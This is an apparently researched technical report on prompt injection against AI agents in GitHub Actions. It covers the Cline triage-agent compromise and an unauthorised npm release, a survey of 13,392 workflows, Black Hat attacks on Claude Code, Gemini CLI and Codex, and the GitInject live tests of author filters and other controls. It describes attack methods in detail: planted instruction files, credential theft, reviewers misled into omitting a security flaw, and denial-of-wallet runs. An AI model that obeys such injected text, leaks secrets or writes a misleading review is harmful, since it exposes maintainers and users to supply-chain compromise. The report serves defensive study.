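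The attack depended on Claude running commands, so Cline could have prevented it by removing command-line access while still letting anyone start the agent. Khan recommends limiting a sorting agent to reading files and making the few GitHub calls that the job requires. An outsider could still have misled Claude into applying a wrong label or posting a false comment, but a maintainer could have corrected either. Of the controls available in December, limiting the agent's tools offered the best trade-off, because sorting issues does not require the tools that made the attack possible.

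Snyk agrees about the tools and also advises projects never to paste outsiders' text directly into a prompt. This advice has the same limit as GitHub's remedy for script injection, because the agent still has to read the issue.

If the nightly workflow had not used the shared storage, taking over the sorting agent would not have given an attacker the release credentials. Cline's production workflow already avoided that storage, and Khan estimates that doing the same for nightly releases would have added a few minutes of build time. He also recommends a separate package and separate credentials for nightly releases. Someone who stole the nightly credentials could then have harmed only the people who install test versions.

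Isolation would not have protected the key that the sorting workflow used to pay for Claude, so an attacker could still have stolen it and run up a bill. But isolation works no matter how an attacker misleads the agent, and it also protects releases if any other workflow that shares the storage is compromised. A project that wants to serve outsiders should therefore use isolation even if its agent has few tools.

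When Cline started to replace its credentials on 9 February, deleting the right token would have prevented the release of 17 February, but not the theft. If the break-in began on 28 January, the attacker may already have had working credentials for up to twelve days, and could have published something during that time.

Answering Khan's first report would have helped more. Cline had 27 days between that report and the suspected attack, and it later removed the workflow in half an hour.

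The limit on the workflow's token reduced the risk of unauthorised changes to the source code. Rizwan reports that every change to Cline's main branch during the exposure came from an authorised team member or from a contributor whose work the team had reviewed. The release process remained vulnerable, and a source code review could not detect the attack because the attacker published a package without changing the source code.

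### The harm and Cline's repairs

The unauthorised release contained the same program as the previous version, plus an instruction to install OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that runs on the user's computer. Rizwan calls OpenClaw legitimate and says nobody gained access to user data. Cline compared its npm releases with the source code, traced its editor extensions to authorised workflow runs, and found no other unauthorised version.

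Outside experts disagree about how serious the incident was. Plate (2026), a researcher at the security company Endor Labs, considers the overall impact low. He told The Hacker News that the release did not install or start OpenClaw's background service. Likhith calls OpenClaw a particularly dangerous payload because it can run commands and read credentials on the machine, but this describes what an attacker could do once OpenClaw was running. On the evidence so far, Plate's account of what the release did fits the actual harm better.

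The potential harm was much larger. Khan found that the nightly workflow also held the credentials for Cline's code editor extensions. Snyk, which has a security partnership with Cline, says Cline has more than five million users, and a malicious extension update could have reached many of them automatically. Cline had properly replaced the extension credentials on 9 February, but before then none of its controls would have prevented an attacker from delivering a harmful payload.

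StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared. According to Likhith, earlier releases had come from GitHub through trusted publishing, which links each package to the workflow run that built it, but this one came from an ordinary user account. Cline already had a safer way to publish, but npm still accepted the old token. The company now publishes to npm only through GitHub workflows and keeps no long-lived npm tokens.

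Cline also removed the shared storage from every workflow that handles publishing credentials. When it revokes a credential, it now tests that credential directly instead of relying on a management page. It is setting up a formal process for security reports, with deadlines for answering them.

The company removed its AI sorting workflows, which eliminated the risk from an open trigger and returned the sorting to its maintainers. Rizwan says any future automation will be read-only and have no command line. Taken literally, this means an agent could only suggest labels to a maintainer, not apply them.

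### Changes to the wildcard setting

In January 2026, while Khan was waiting for Cline to reply, a proposed change in Anthropic's repository would have required projects that used the wildcard to set a separate option acknowledging the risk. The proposal listed the problem as low severity. Anthropic apparently did not adopt the change, since the security page as of June 2026 still describes the wildcard without that requirement.

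On 24 February, the day Cline published its post-mortem, Anthropic merged a smaller measure. *Add non-write users check workflow* (OctavianGuzu, 2026) describes a check that comments on pull requests that add or change the setting, asking for a security review. The comment makes such a change harder to overlook, but a reviewer still has to recognise when it is unsafe.

Anthropic has also tried to make open triggers less harmful. When a project's settings admit people without write access, the action now tries to remove credentials from the environment where Claude's commands run. Anthropic says this reduces the risk but does not eliminate it. Microsoft (2026) found that the protection covered commands but not Claude's tool for reading files. In a laboratory test, an outsider's text could still lead Claude to disclose the project's Anthropic key. Microsoft reported the problem on 29 April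 2026, and Anthropic fixed it on 5 May. eSecurity Planet's *Claude Code GitHub Actions Flaw Created Supply Chain Attack Risk* describes a separate finding that misuse of the same setting could expose GitHub tokens and let an attacker gain further privileges by chaining workflows.

Microsoft advises projects never to let one workflow combine all three parts of a slightly wider version of the "lethal trifecta": exposure to untrusted text, access to secrets, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. An agent that labels strangers' bug reports already has the first and third. To follow the rule, a project would have to keep every secret out of the agent's reach, including the key used to pay for the agent's own runs.

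## A survey of 13,392 workflows: how often the caller is checked

In *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (May 2026), Shenao Wang and colleagues tried to count how many other projects let outsiders start a model, as Cline did. They searched 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories for places where an outsider's text could reach a model, and checked whether anything kept the outsider from starting the run. They found such places in 881 workflows, 362 of which had an effective check on the caller, meaning the actor whose event starts the run.

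### How the survey worked

Wang and colleagues collected 1,027 ready-made components, such as Claude Code Action, from the AI category of GitHub's marketplace and added eight from keyword searches, including OpenAI's Codex Action. They could analyse the settings of 1,033 of these components.

A language model classified each component by whether it could act or only return text, whether projects could supply the prompt, whether later steps could use the answer, and whether projects could restrict who started it. Two of the survey's authors then checked 100 records by hand, and their classifications matched the model's on 95.9% of the entries.

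Only 21 of the 1,033 components (2%) offered explicit control over the caller, but the control is less rare in practice than that figure suggests. The 1,033 include 301 components that don't use a language model, and only 292 have the combination of settings that an attack would need. Even if all 21 are among those 292, they make up only 7% of that group. Projects also rely heavily on a few components. Claude Code Action appears in 5,212 workflows and Codex Action in 492, and both can check the caller. If few workflows use both, about 43% of the surveyed workflows had such a control available.

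The researchers wrote a program called TaintAWI to analyse the workflows. It uses taint analysis, a standard technique that marks data from an untrusted source and tracks where it ends up. Here the untrusted data includes the titles and text of issues and pull requests, as well as comments, branch names and commit messages.

TaintAWI reports a workflow if the marked text enters the prompt of an agent with tools. It also reports one if the text enters any model's prompt and the model's answer goes to a script that changes something. For example, a model with no tools might read a crash report and suggest labels, which a script then applies. Because TaintAWI has no way to determine what the model will write, it treats every answer as possibly influenced by the outsider's text.

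It then excludes routes that a guard blocks. A guard can be an allowlist in the component or a condition in the workflow file, such as a maintainer's approval or a label that only trusted people apply. An allowlist with a wildcard doesn't count as a guard. Neither does a prompt that tells the model to ignore injected instructions, because the same model processes both the prompt and the attack.

### The 881 workflows with a risky route

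| Location of the effective guard | Workflows | Share of the 881 |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the component | 306 | 34.7% |
| Only in the workflow file | 27 | 3.1% |
| In both | 29 | 3.3% |
| No effective guard found | 519 | 58.9% |

In the other 12,511 workflows, TaintAWI detected no route from an outsider's text to an agent or a script. By its analysis, then, most of the AI workflows were not open to this kind of attack. More than half of those that did pass outsiders' text to a model let the outsider start the run.

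Most of the guards were in the components. The component had a guard in 335 workflows, while the workflow file had one in only 56, including 29 workflows that had both. Wang and colleagues conclude that it is fragile to rely on each workflow's author to add a check. An author whose component already checks the caller has little reason to add another check, but guards in the workflow file were no more common where the component provided no effective guard. Only 27 of those 546 workflows (5%) had one, compared with 29 of the 335 (9%) whose component did provide a guard.

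An "effective" guard only stops outsiders from starting the run on their own, so some of the risk in the 362 guarded workflows now depends on whoever approves it or applies the label.

A label guard fails if an outsider can get the label applied. In September 2025 GitHub released a component that assesses an issue when it receives a chosen label, and recommended using it with issue templates, which can apply that label automatically.

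The researchers describe a manual review of the 519 reported workflows but not of the 362 guarded ones, so some of those guards may not work. They also excluded flaws in the components. GMO Flatt Security found one such flaw in Claude Code Action, where one mode had been missing part of its caller check, so outsiders could bypass it.

### What "confirmed" means

Wang and colleagues reviewed the 519 reports by hand, confirmed 496 as exploitable and dismissed 23 as false alarms. They confirmed a report if an attacker could start the run and get text through to an agent or a script that can change something. They assumed the attacker could open issues, send pull requests and post comments, but couldn't change workflow files, repository settings, protected branches or secrets. They also assumed nobody had taken over a maintainer's account or GitHub itself.

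The researchers don't report attacking any live project or finding that anyone had been harmed. A confirmed case shows only that an outsider's text can reach the model. The survey did not measure how often a model would follow instructions in that text, so the 496 cases can't be used to estimate how many attacks would succeed.

Most of the confirmed cases also involve a model without tools rather than an agent. An outsider's text reached an agent's prompt in 103 cases and reached a script through a model's answer in 419; 26 cases were in both groups. In the second group, the danger depends on how carefully the project wrote the script. A script that accepts only labels from a fixed list lets an attacker do much less than one that pastes the model's answer into a command.

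The possible consequences vary just as widely. In 391 cases the workflow could write to GitHub, which includes adding a label or posting a comment as well as more serious changes. In 307 cases it could run commands or other tools, and in 81 it could change files. Many cases fall into more than one category.

Some of the projects may be inactive. Of the 496 cases, 343 were previously unknown, and the researchers prioritized reporting the 187 whose repositories had at least one GitHub star (a user's bookmark) or one successful workflow run. The other 156 apparently had neither, so their workflows could be exploitable in theory without ever having run successfully.

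The survey could also have missed cases. The researchers ran four other scanning tools on the same workflows and sampled 400 alerts that TaintAWI had not raised, of which 13 were real. The survey also didn't cover private repositories, which companies may configure differently.

### Cases by component

The confirmed cases are spread very unevenly across components. The percentages below are calculated from the survey's counts by dividing each component's confirmed cases by the number of workflows found for it.

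| Component | Publisher | Caller control | Workflows found | Confirmed cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ai-inference | GitHub | no | 795 | 393 | 49% |
| run-gemini-cli | Google | no | 244 | 31 | 13% |
| claude-code-base-action | Anthropic | no | 227 | 20 | 9% |
| codex-action | OpenAI | yes | 492 | 14 | 3% |
| claude-code-action | Anthropic | yes | 5,212 | 13 | 0.25% |

The components with caller control have the lowest shares, as one would expect if the control works. But this doesn't prove that the control caused the difference, because projects use these components for different jobs. The component ai-inference, for example, only sends a prompt to a model and returns the answer. GitHub suggests using it to check new issues and pull requests for spam. A spam check that ran only for people with write access would be pointless, since they are not the ones sending spam. If ai-inference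 had a caller control, many of its users would have to turn the control off.

Copying also inflates some of the counts. GitHub published a sample workflow that used ai-inference to summarise new issues, and 93 of the 519 reports came from copies of an old, unsafe version of it. Those reports don't reflect independent decisions about security. But copying can't explain the whole gap, because ai-inference still has a share of about 43% without those 93 in either the cases or the workflows.

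The two columns of counts may not match exactly either. A workflow that uses two components can appear in both rows, and the researchers counted each component's workflows from search results that they later trimmed. The published figures also contain small inconsistencies. For example, the paper gives 7,258 as the total for the ten most used components, but the ten numbers it lists add up to 7,858.

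Caller control can't be the only factor, because Codex Action also has it and its share is 11 times that of Claude Code Action. The closest comparison is between Anthropic's two components, which both run Claude Code. The base version has no caller control, and its share is about 35 times that of Claude Code Action. The two components probably have different users, though, since a project that picks the base version may want to build its own unusual workflow.

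A fairer comparison would include only the workflows that pass outsiders' text to a model, leaving out the thousands that were never at risk. Wang and colleagues don't divide the guarded workflows by component, but Claude Code Action and Codex Action are the only two of the ten most used components with caller control, so they probably account for most of the 335 workflows with a guard in the component. If they account for all 335, about 7% of their at-risk workflows were open (27 of 362), compared with about 95% for all the other components together. This rough estimate suggests that when a component comes with a caller check, most projects leave it on.

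### The argument for safe defaults

Wang and colleagues argue that component developers should build in the protection. They recommend a caller check that stays on unless a project turns it off, separate inputs for maintainers' instructions and outsiders' text, and, where possible, restricted outputs, such as a label from an approved list.

The figures on guards support the first recommendation. A few developers can build in a check that protects thousands of workflows, whereas the people who write those workflows rarely add one. Built-in protection is also easier to fix. In late February 2026, GitHub corrected its sample for summarising issues, but projects that had already copied the file did not get the correction. A project that refers to a component by its major version number usually gets fixes automatically.

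The same arrangement means one mistake in a component's check can expose every project that relies on it. That is a reason to test the check thoroughly, and perhaps to add a second guard to workflows that hold valuable credentials. Leaving the check out is hard to justify on these grounds, because 95% of authors whose component had no working check did not write their own.

A more serious difficulty is that some projects, such as Cline and OpenAI's own Codex repository, want outsiders to start the model. The Codex repository used Codex Action to suggest labels for new issues, and OpenAI set the allowlist to a wildcard so that anyone could trigger it. For a workflow like this, restricting callers by default mostly makes the decision to open access visible, and the protection has to come from later controls.

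A caller check also can't help when no outsider starts the run. The researchers criticise Google's run-gemini-cli for having had no default caller check, but the official Google sample they point to sorts issues on a schedule, so a timer starts the run. The sample's weakness was in how it checked the model's output. A script checked that the model had chosen valid labels, but not that the issue it named was one of those it had been asked to sort. One outsider's issue could therefore change the labels on somebody else's issue or pull request. More than 100 workflows had adopted the sample or something close to it. Google fixed the sample after the researchers reported the problem, and also revised its security guidance.

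For public workflows, the researchers suggest giving the agent only the issue's number and letting it fetch the text with a restricted command. This keeps the outsider's words out of the maintainers' instructions, but the agent still has to read them, as with Snyk's similar advice. TaintAWI could also miss the text's path to the agent, because it follows text through the workflow file and the agent would fetch the issue on its own, so a project could pass the scan without being much safer.

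### Maintainers' responses

Of the 496 confirmed cases, 153 had already been reported by others but were still unfixed when Wang and colleagues examined them, which suggests that slow responses are common. Cline also left a warning unanswered for weeks.

For 102 of the 187 new priority cases, the researchers found no private way to report a security problem to the project. They asked those projects to set one up and did not publish the details. They formally reported the other 85 cases.

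Twenty-six responses had arrived by the time of publication. Maintainers had fixed 21 of the cases and accepted three more as valid, while OpenAI and Google had acknowledged the remaining two. One of the fixed workflows belonged to a project run by OWASP, which publishes security advice on this subject. The high rate of agreement is some evidence that the findings were sound, but maintainers who thought a report was wrong may not have answered.

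### Novee Security's tests

In August 2026 Elad Meged, a researcher at Novee Security, presented attacks on Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex at the security conference Black Hat USA. He had tested each agent in its own developer's repository. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reports that a single issue from an outsider could be enough to start an attack. Meged's attacks showed what an outsider could do after getting through the kind of open route that Wang and colleagues looked for.

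Meged's results weaken the case for keeping the trigger open and relying on limits to the agent's tools, though such limits would have been enough at Cline. Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, reports that Meged could still extract secrets from Claude Code's workflow after Anthropic had removed its command-line access. Meged found three flaws there, each after Anthropic had fixed the one before. Limiting tools is therefore safer when the workflow holds no secrets worth stealing.

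In OpenAI's flawed workflow, two stages shared the same files. An outsider could influence what the first stage left behind, and the second stage, which had more authority, treated it as trusted. OpenAI split the stages into isolated jobs in response. Google gave the flaw in Gemini CLI the maximum severity score of 10 and changed how the program determines what to trust when it runs unattended.

Underhill and Witts both say the agents were running in their default configurations. They probably mean the workflows as the three companies had set them up for their own use, since not every component lets outsiders in by default. Claude Code Action, for example, normally requires write access. Other projects often copy such workflows, so Meged's advice to "read the defaults, not the documentation" applies to those projects too.

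SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reports that Novee found similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories. SC Media took the figure from another news site, HackRead, and doesn't explain how Novee counted the repositories or which configurations it considered similar. Some of these repositories may be among the 440 in which Wang and colleagues confirmed cases, so adding the two numbers could count some repositories twice. According to Witts, the three companies have patched all the flaws that Meged found. Underhill warns that organisations with similar multi-stage workflows may still be vulnerable, because OpenAI fixed only its own repository.

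## A live test of author filters on AI code reviewers

Jafar Isbarov of Virginia Tech and three colleagues compared different controls on the same attacks in *GitInject*, published in June 2026 and revised in November. Wang and colleagues had counted open routes to a model, and Meged had shown that some of them lead to secrets, but neither had made this comparison. Isbarov's team attacked AI code reviewers in real GitHub workflows, with and without an author filter, and recorded how much useful work the reviewers still did. With the filter on, all nine attacks in the comparison failed, and the reviewers completed four of five useful tasks.

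### How the test worked

The researchers' software, also called GitInject, creates a new public repository for each run, copies in a workflow file and some sample code, and opens a pull request or issue that contains the attack. GitHub then runs the workflow as it would for any other project. When the run ends, the software deletes the repository after checking what happened in it. According to *We cannot simulate AI security research*, a July 2026 post by GitInject's makers, the attacker and the project's owner have separate accounts, so GitHub applies its normal rules for outsiders.

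The workflows used Claude Code Action, Codex Action, Google's Gemini CLI and Cline. The researchers ran every attack five times against each model they tried it on.

The software usually checked whether an attack had succeeded by looking for direct evidence, such as a secret in a public comment. The researchers avoided using a language model for this because an attack that misled the reviewer might also mislead the judge. But when an attack aimed to make the reviewer overlook a flaw, a missing warning left no direct evidence, so a language model judged those reviews and the researchers checked each verdict by hand.

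### Live runs and simulations

Earlier tests of prompt injection mostly used simulators, which imitate an agent's tools and return prepared answers. In a real project, an attack's result also depends on what GitHub leaves on the runner, which network connections the runner allows and what the workflow's token can do. A simulator that omits these details can overstate or understate the risk.

A test on a simulated runner can miss attacks that would work on a real one. For example, the standard step that copies a project's code to the runner can also leave the workflow's token there. A simulated runner has no such token, so a misled agent finds nothing and the simulator records a failed attack.

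Testing from the repository owner's account can also make an attack appear to work when it would fail from an outsider's account. In one attack, misleading text in a test log led Claude to move a project's release tag, which marks the version that users download, to code nobody had reviewed. The attack succeeded in all five runs from the owner's account. From an outsider's account, the workflow never started, because when a pull request comes from a fork, GitHub leaves out a detail that the workflow's start condition needs. The researchers dropped this attack from their results because only someone who could already push code to the repository could use it.

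The size of this gap is uncertain. The first version of the paper reported that the AgentDojo simulator missed 71% of the attacks that worked in live runs. That comparison covered 100 combinations of model, attack and task, of which 80 succeeded live. The revised version compares three simulators on 69 combinations, of which only 14 succeeded live. Removing 31 combinations from the original set would have left at least 49 successes, so the researchers must also have rerun or reclassified some of the live results. The 71% figure therefore shouldn't be applied to the revised test.

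The GitInject post makes the same argument against the survey by Wang and colleagues. It predicts that most of the survey's reported vulnerabilities will fail in practice, because an attacker must start the workflow, get text to the model, mislead the model and then find something worth taking. This is a reasonable warning about a survey that ran no attacks, but the post doesn't report testing the survey's cases either. It also claims, without giving a count, that almost nobody lets outsiders start these workflows automatically. The survey found 519 workflows with an open route, about 4% of those it examined.

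### The eleven attacks

The researchers tried eleven attacks in 23 combinations of attack and workflow. In the table, a combination counts as successful if the attack worked on at least one of the models they tested.

| Aim of the attack | Combinations tried | Combinations that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain a credential | 10 | 5 |
| Make the reviewer overlook a flaw | 6 | 5 |
| Reveal private information | 3 | 1 |
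| Run up the project's bill | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 23 | 15 |

How the text reached the agent often mattered more than the requested action. In six of the eleven attacks, the outsider's pull request added an instruction file, which the agent loaded as guidance from the project. Seven of the nine models compared followed such files. Six of the nine refused all similar requests in the text of a pull request or issue. This comparison excludes the attacks on the project's bill.

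The researchers tested whether the wording was responsible by having a model rewrite two of the attacks ten ways each and running them against Claude Sonnet 4.5. All 20 versions worked when placed in an instruction file, and none worked when placed in the pull request's text. This is good evidence for that model and workflow, but the researchers didn't repeat the check on others.

Newer models did not always resist better. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 ignored the instruction files that older models from the same companies had followed, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Google model in the test, followed them every time. A project therefore can't assume that upgrading its model will solve the problem.

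*GitInject* overstates what an outsider could do to a newly set-up project when it describes all the tested providers as vulnerable in their default configuration. Google's sample workflow starts on the ordinary pull request event. According to GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target*, when that event comes from a fork, the run gets a read-only token and no other secrets, so the agent would normally lack the key it needs to call its model. The researchers therefore switched the Gemini workflow to the pull_request_target event, which does supply secrets. Google documents that option with a security warning.

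The researchers kept the ordinary event for Claude and Codex, so if a public project copied those workflows, a run triggered from an outsider's fork should normally not get the model key. For Claude, the project would also have to turn off the default write-access check before an outsider could start the agent. The results are best read as showing what can happen once a project has let outsiders start a working agent.

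GitHub has since made the Gemini setup harder to recreate. Since June 2026, its standard step for copying code to the runner has refused by default to fetch an outsider's code in the most common unsafe ways during a pull_request_target run (GitHub, 2026). GitHub also plans to block that event by default in public repositories from 2 December, having postponed the change from 2 November (*pull_request_target blocked by default December 2*, 2026). Projects can opt out of both protections, and neither covers an agent triggered by a comment, as in the tested Cline workflow.

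### Comparing the controls

The researchers then tested several controls on the reviewers. They left out the two attacks that arrive through issues, because every control in the comparison applies to pull requests. To measure the cost of each control, they also gave the reviewers five ordinary tasks:

- finding a vulnerability in new code
- noticing a gap in the tests
- recognising a false alarm about a leaked secret
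- checking that a security fix worked
- spotting documentation that no longer matched the code

| Controls | Useful tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| Author filter | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 |
| Three inexpensive technical limits | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 |
| The same limits plus the author filter | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 |
| Advisory-only permissions | 4 of 5 | 9 of 9 |

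The first row is a baseline and is weak evidence of how often attacks succeed in general, because the researchers chose attacks they already knew could work and paired each with a workflow and model for the test. There are few useful tasks, so a single failure lowers the score by 20 percentage points.

The author filter checks who opened the pull request and starts the agent only if that person is on a trusted list. Pull requests from anyone else get no AI review.

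The technical limits let anyone start the agent but remove things that an attack needs. *GitInject* describes several, such as stopping the copying step from saving the token on the runner, taking command-line tools away from the agent, and deleting instruction files from a pull request before the agent starts. With three low-effort limits in place, two attacks still succeeded. They were probably the request for approval in the pull request's text and the attack that runs up the project's bill, since neither needs a saved token, a command or an instruction file.

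These limits can also interfere with ordinary work. Some reviews need the command line, and deleting every documentation file from a pull request would hide legitimate changes to those files. The setting that stops GitHub from saving the token doesn't cause these problems, and the researchers recommend it for any project that uses the copying step, with or without an AI agent.

An agent with advisory-only permissions can comment on a pull request but can't merge it. All nine attacks succeeded, although this score doesn't account for what a human might do afterwards.

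### The author filter's zero

All nine attacks came from accounts outside the trusted list. The filter stopped them by refusing to serve those accounts, so the agents never read the attacks and did not get better at recognising them.

Like any identity check, the filter would have let through an attack from a trusted account. The comparison didn't include a compromised insider, but the release-tag attack that the researchers dropped gives some idea of the danger, since it worked in all five runs from the owner's account.

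The comparison also didn't cover harmful files that a project had already merged. Suppose an outsider's pull request adds an instruction file and a maintainer merges it, thinking it is documentation. When a trusted colleague later opens a pull request, the filter allows it, and the agent loads the outsider's instructions along with the rest of the project. An author filter that checks only who opened the latest pull request can't detect this.

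The author filter had already refused every attacker in the test, so adding the technical limits, as in the fourth row, seems to lose a useful task without any benefit. The limits could still help against a stolen account, because an agent without command-line tools can do less damage whoever starts it. A project that relied on the table alone might drop the limits and lose protection in cases the researchers didn't test.

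Five runs are also too few to rule out an attack that works only occasionally. The researchers use the Wilson interval, a standard way to estimate the range of success rates that fits a small sample. When an attack fails in all n runs, the upper end of the 95% interval is:

upper limit = 1.96² / (n + 1.96²)

For five runs, the upper limit is 3.84 / 8.84, or about 43%. An attack with a true success rate of 43% would fail five times in a row about 6% of the time. Lowering the upper limit to 1% would take about 380 failures in a row.

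The 43% limit is probably far too pessimistic for the author filter, because comparing an account with a list should give the same answer every time. The limit matters more when the result depends on the model. Claude Opus 4.7 ignored the planted instruction files in all five runs, but an attack that works one time in ten would fail all five times 59% of the time. If the runs were independent, an attacker who sent 20 such pull requests would have an 88% chance of at least one success.

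### Service to outsiders

The filter blocked only one in five useful tasks in the test, presumably because most of those tasks came from people on the trusted list. The loss depends on who contributes to the project. If a project receives 100 pull requests a month and 60 come from outsiders, the agent reviews 40 and the maintainers review the other 60 without its help. That project loses 60% of its AI reviews, three times the share lost in the test. A company whose employees write nearly all of its code would lose almost none.

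The author filter also removes AI review from outsiders' contributions, which the project knows least about. This reduces the risk from prompt injection, but the agent can't find security flaws in that code, and human reviewers have to catch more of the ordinary mistakes.

A project can restore AI reviews for some contributors by adding them to the allowlist, but an attacker could then use any of their accounts to start the agent. For the Cline workflow, which anyone could start with a comment, the researchers suggest allowing only members and owners of the organisation. That would still exclude a regular contributor who had never joined.

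The researchers conclude that a project that must accept outside pull requests needs either human review of the changes its AI agent approves or an agent with permission only to advise. In both cases, outsiders can still trigger the agent, and a person must catch its mistakes.

### Misleading advice

The advisory-only result was nine out of nine because the researchers judged each attack by its original aim. Some attacks aimed to obtain a credential or run up a bill, which doesn't require permission to merge code. Others aimed for a review that failed to mention a flaw. An advisory-only agent can still write such a review, although it can't put the flaw into the main version by itself.

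In one of these attacks, the pull request added a security check with a flaw that would let an attacker guess a secret value much faster. It also added an instruction file that led Claude to leave this kind of code out of its review. Claude commented on other matters but didn't report the flaw. Claude found the flaw in a comparison run without the instruction file.

With advisory-only permissions, a human has to decide whether to merge that pull request. If the maintainer reads the code independently and finds the flaw, the control has prevented harm that the researchers' score doesn't show. But the maintainer may take the clean review as a sign that someone has already checked the security, and look less carefully than they would have without an agent. The researchers measured how often the agent was misled but didn't test human reviewers, so their results can't show how often either happens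 or how likely a flaw is to reach users.

Advisory-only permissions therefore suit a project whose maintainers would review every change thoroughly anyway, but they offer much less protection if the project adopted the agent to reduce that review work.

### Approval before a run

A project can also leave the trigger open but hold each outsider's run until a maintainer approves it. GitHub introduced this requirement for first-time contributors in April 2021. GitHub says it is meant to stop people from misusing the project's computing time, which is a simpler problem than deciding whether a text will mislead an AI agent.

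According to *GitInject*, withholding approval blocks the attack completely, because the agent never starts and so can't spend money, disclose a credential or write a misleading review. Once the maintainer approves the run, the agent reads the same pull request with the same permissions as in an open workflow, so the exposure returns. The researchers therefore gave this control no score in their comparison.

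A project can require a maintainer to look at each contribution and approve the AI review before it runs, instead of using an author filter to decide in advance whom to trust. This lets the project use the AI reviewer on contributions from outsiders it has never met, but the protection depends on how well the maintainer can spot an attack. The maintainer also has to inspect the pull request before getting any help from the AI.

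GitHub's *Approving workflow runs from forks* advises maintainers to look especially at the workflow directory, the same advice GitHub gives for Copilot's changes. But a file that misleads an AI reviewer may be elsewhere and look like documentation, so a maintainer who checks only that directory could miss it. Maintainers also need to check any file that the agent loads as instructions. The researchers warn that providers keep adding more of these files, so a list that is complete today may not cover the next version of the agent.

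GitHub deletes runs that have waited more than 30 days for approval. If maintainers ignore a request, the agent never starts, which is safe but leaves the contributor without a review. This approval may not cover every trigger, because GitHub lists it among the protections for the ordinary pull request event, not for pull_request_target.

Since 28 July 2026, GitHub has also held some public-repository runs that it considers potentially malicious. TechRepublic reports that GitHub connected this measure to attacks in which attackers used stolen credentials to add malicious workflow files. The hold may therefore catch some runs from trusted accounts, which an author filter would admit. GitHub has not disclosed how it identifies suspicious runs or how many false alarms it expects, so outsiders can't judge how much protection this adds. Someone with write access still has to decide whether to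 release a held run, and a released run continues normally. TechRepublic advises maintainers to pass unclear cases to someone else instead of approving them to clear the queue.

### The cost of unwanted runs

The researchers also measured the cost of a denial-of-wallet attack, in which an outsider fills a pull request description up to GitHub's limit of 65,536 characters and asks the agent for a very long answer. A run cost the project $1.11 when the model complied. It still cost $0.32 when the model refused, because Claude Code Action resends the whole conversation to the model at every step.

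Token prices explain most of the higher figure. Providers charge by the token, a unit of text, and the description contains about 22,100 of them. Reading it once costs $0.11 at $5 per million tokens, and an answer of 32,000 tokens costs $0.80 at $25 per million. The remaining $0.20 comes from sending the conversation more than once.

The researchers project that 100 such pull requests would cost between $32 and $111 in model fees and use 400 minutes of running time. They did not run an attack that large, and GitHub's limits on abusive accounts or a spending cap might stop it early. The attacker needs only a free GitHub account. A company would hardly notice these sums, but a volunteer paying for the agent personally might turn it off.

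A run costs about 70% less if the model detects the attack, while an author filter avoids the whole model fee for outsiders' pull requests. Limiting the size of pull requests would also reduce the cost of each attack, but would block large legitimate contributions.

Requiring approval for every run avoids the model fees but takes up maintainers' time. If a maintainer's time is worth $60 an hour, a two-minute check costs $2, nearly twice as much as the most expensive run in the test. A project concerned only about fees would do better to set a spending cap and let the runs go ahead. Approval is easier to justify when the agent can reach valuable credentials or when maintainers rely on its reviews.

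## GitHub Agentic Workflows: restricting what the agent reads as well as who starts it

A trigger restriction checks who starts the agent, but not who wrote the text the agent reads. Two attacks that researchers disclosed in 2026 depended on this gap. In both, a legitimate user started GitHub's Copilot on an issue an outsider had written.

In February, the cloud security company Orca Security disclosed a flaw it called RoguePilot in GitHub Codespaces, which gives developers a ready-made coding environment in the cloud. When a developer opened a codespace from an issue, The Hacker News reports, the Copilot assistant inside it automatically received the issue's text as its prompt. An outsider who wrote the issue could therefore give instructions to an agent that the developer had started, perhaps without meaning to. The attack could expose an access token that, according to SecurityWeek, gave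 read and write access to the repository. Orca demonstrated a full takeover of a repository in its own research, and GitHub patched the flaw after Orca reported it.

In April, the researcher Aonan Guan and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University published "Comment and Control", a set of attacks on three companies' agents. In the Copilot attack, a user assigned an outsider's issue to Copilot, as anyone with write access may do. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* reports that the attack exposed four credentials, including a GitHub token and a token for Copilot's own service. Guan got past all three protections GitHub had placed around the running agent. GitHub first replied that the problem was a known architectural limitation, but later reopened the report and paid a $500 bounty.

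An allowlist at the trigger would not have stopped either attack, because the person who started the agent was allowed to start it. The user who assigned the issue to Copilot could not have spotted the attacker's instructions by reading it, because the browser did not display them. Copilot's filter for hidden text addresses this, but visible instructions would still reach the agent.

### Who can start a workflow

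GitHub Agentic Workflows, an open-source tool that GitHub released in February 2026, can check who wrote the text the agent reads as well as who starts the run. A developer writes a file with some settings and a plain-English description of a task, and the tool turns it into an ordinary workflow that runs an agent such as Copilot, Claude or Codex. GitHub suggests using the tool for tasks that need interpretation, such as sorting issues or investigating failed tests, and keeping conventional workflows for builds and deployments. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*, reports that the tool left public preview on 28 October and is available to every repository on github.com.

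GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a design based on the assumption that an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't, and will misuse the channels it has. GitHub therefore runs the agent in an isolated container behind a firewall and aims to give it no secrets. Even the model's API key stays in a separate container, which forwards the agent's requests. At Cline, by contrast, the agent could reach the model's API key.

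The default trigger rule resembles the one for Copilot's cloud agent. Only people with the admin, maintain or write role can start a workflow. Libre-Chip's *GitHub Agentic Workflows*, a copy of GitHub's instructions for the tool, explains that bots on a separate list can also start it, whatever their role. A project can widen the allowed roles to "read", or to "all" to let anyone start the agent. It can also require a person to approve each run.

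A bot on the allowlist can indirectly let outsiders start the agent. If the bot assigns every new issue to somebody and the workflow starts on assignment, anyone who opens an issue can trigger it.

### Four levels of content

GitHub records how the author of each issue, comment and pull request is connected to the repository. Owners, members of the organisation and invited collaborators have a formal connection. Contributors have had code accepted, and many people who report bugs have no connection. Agentic Workflows decides what the agent may read based on these records and on whether a maintainer has merged the content. A project chooses one of four minimum levels that content must meet for each workflow.

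| Minimum level | What the agent can read |
|---|---|
| merged | Merged pull requests and commits on the main branch, whoever wrote them |
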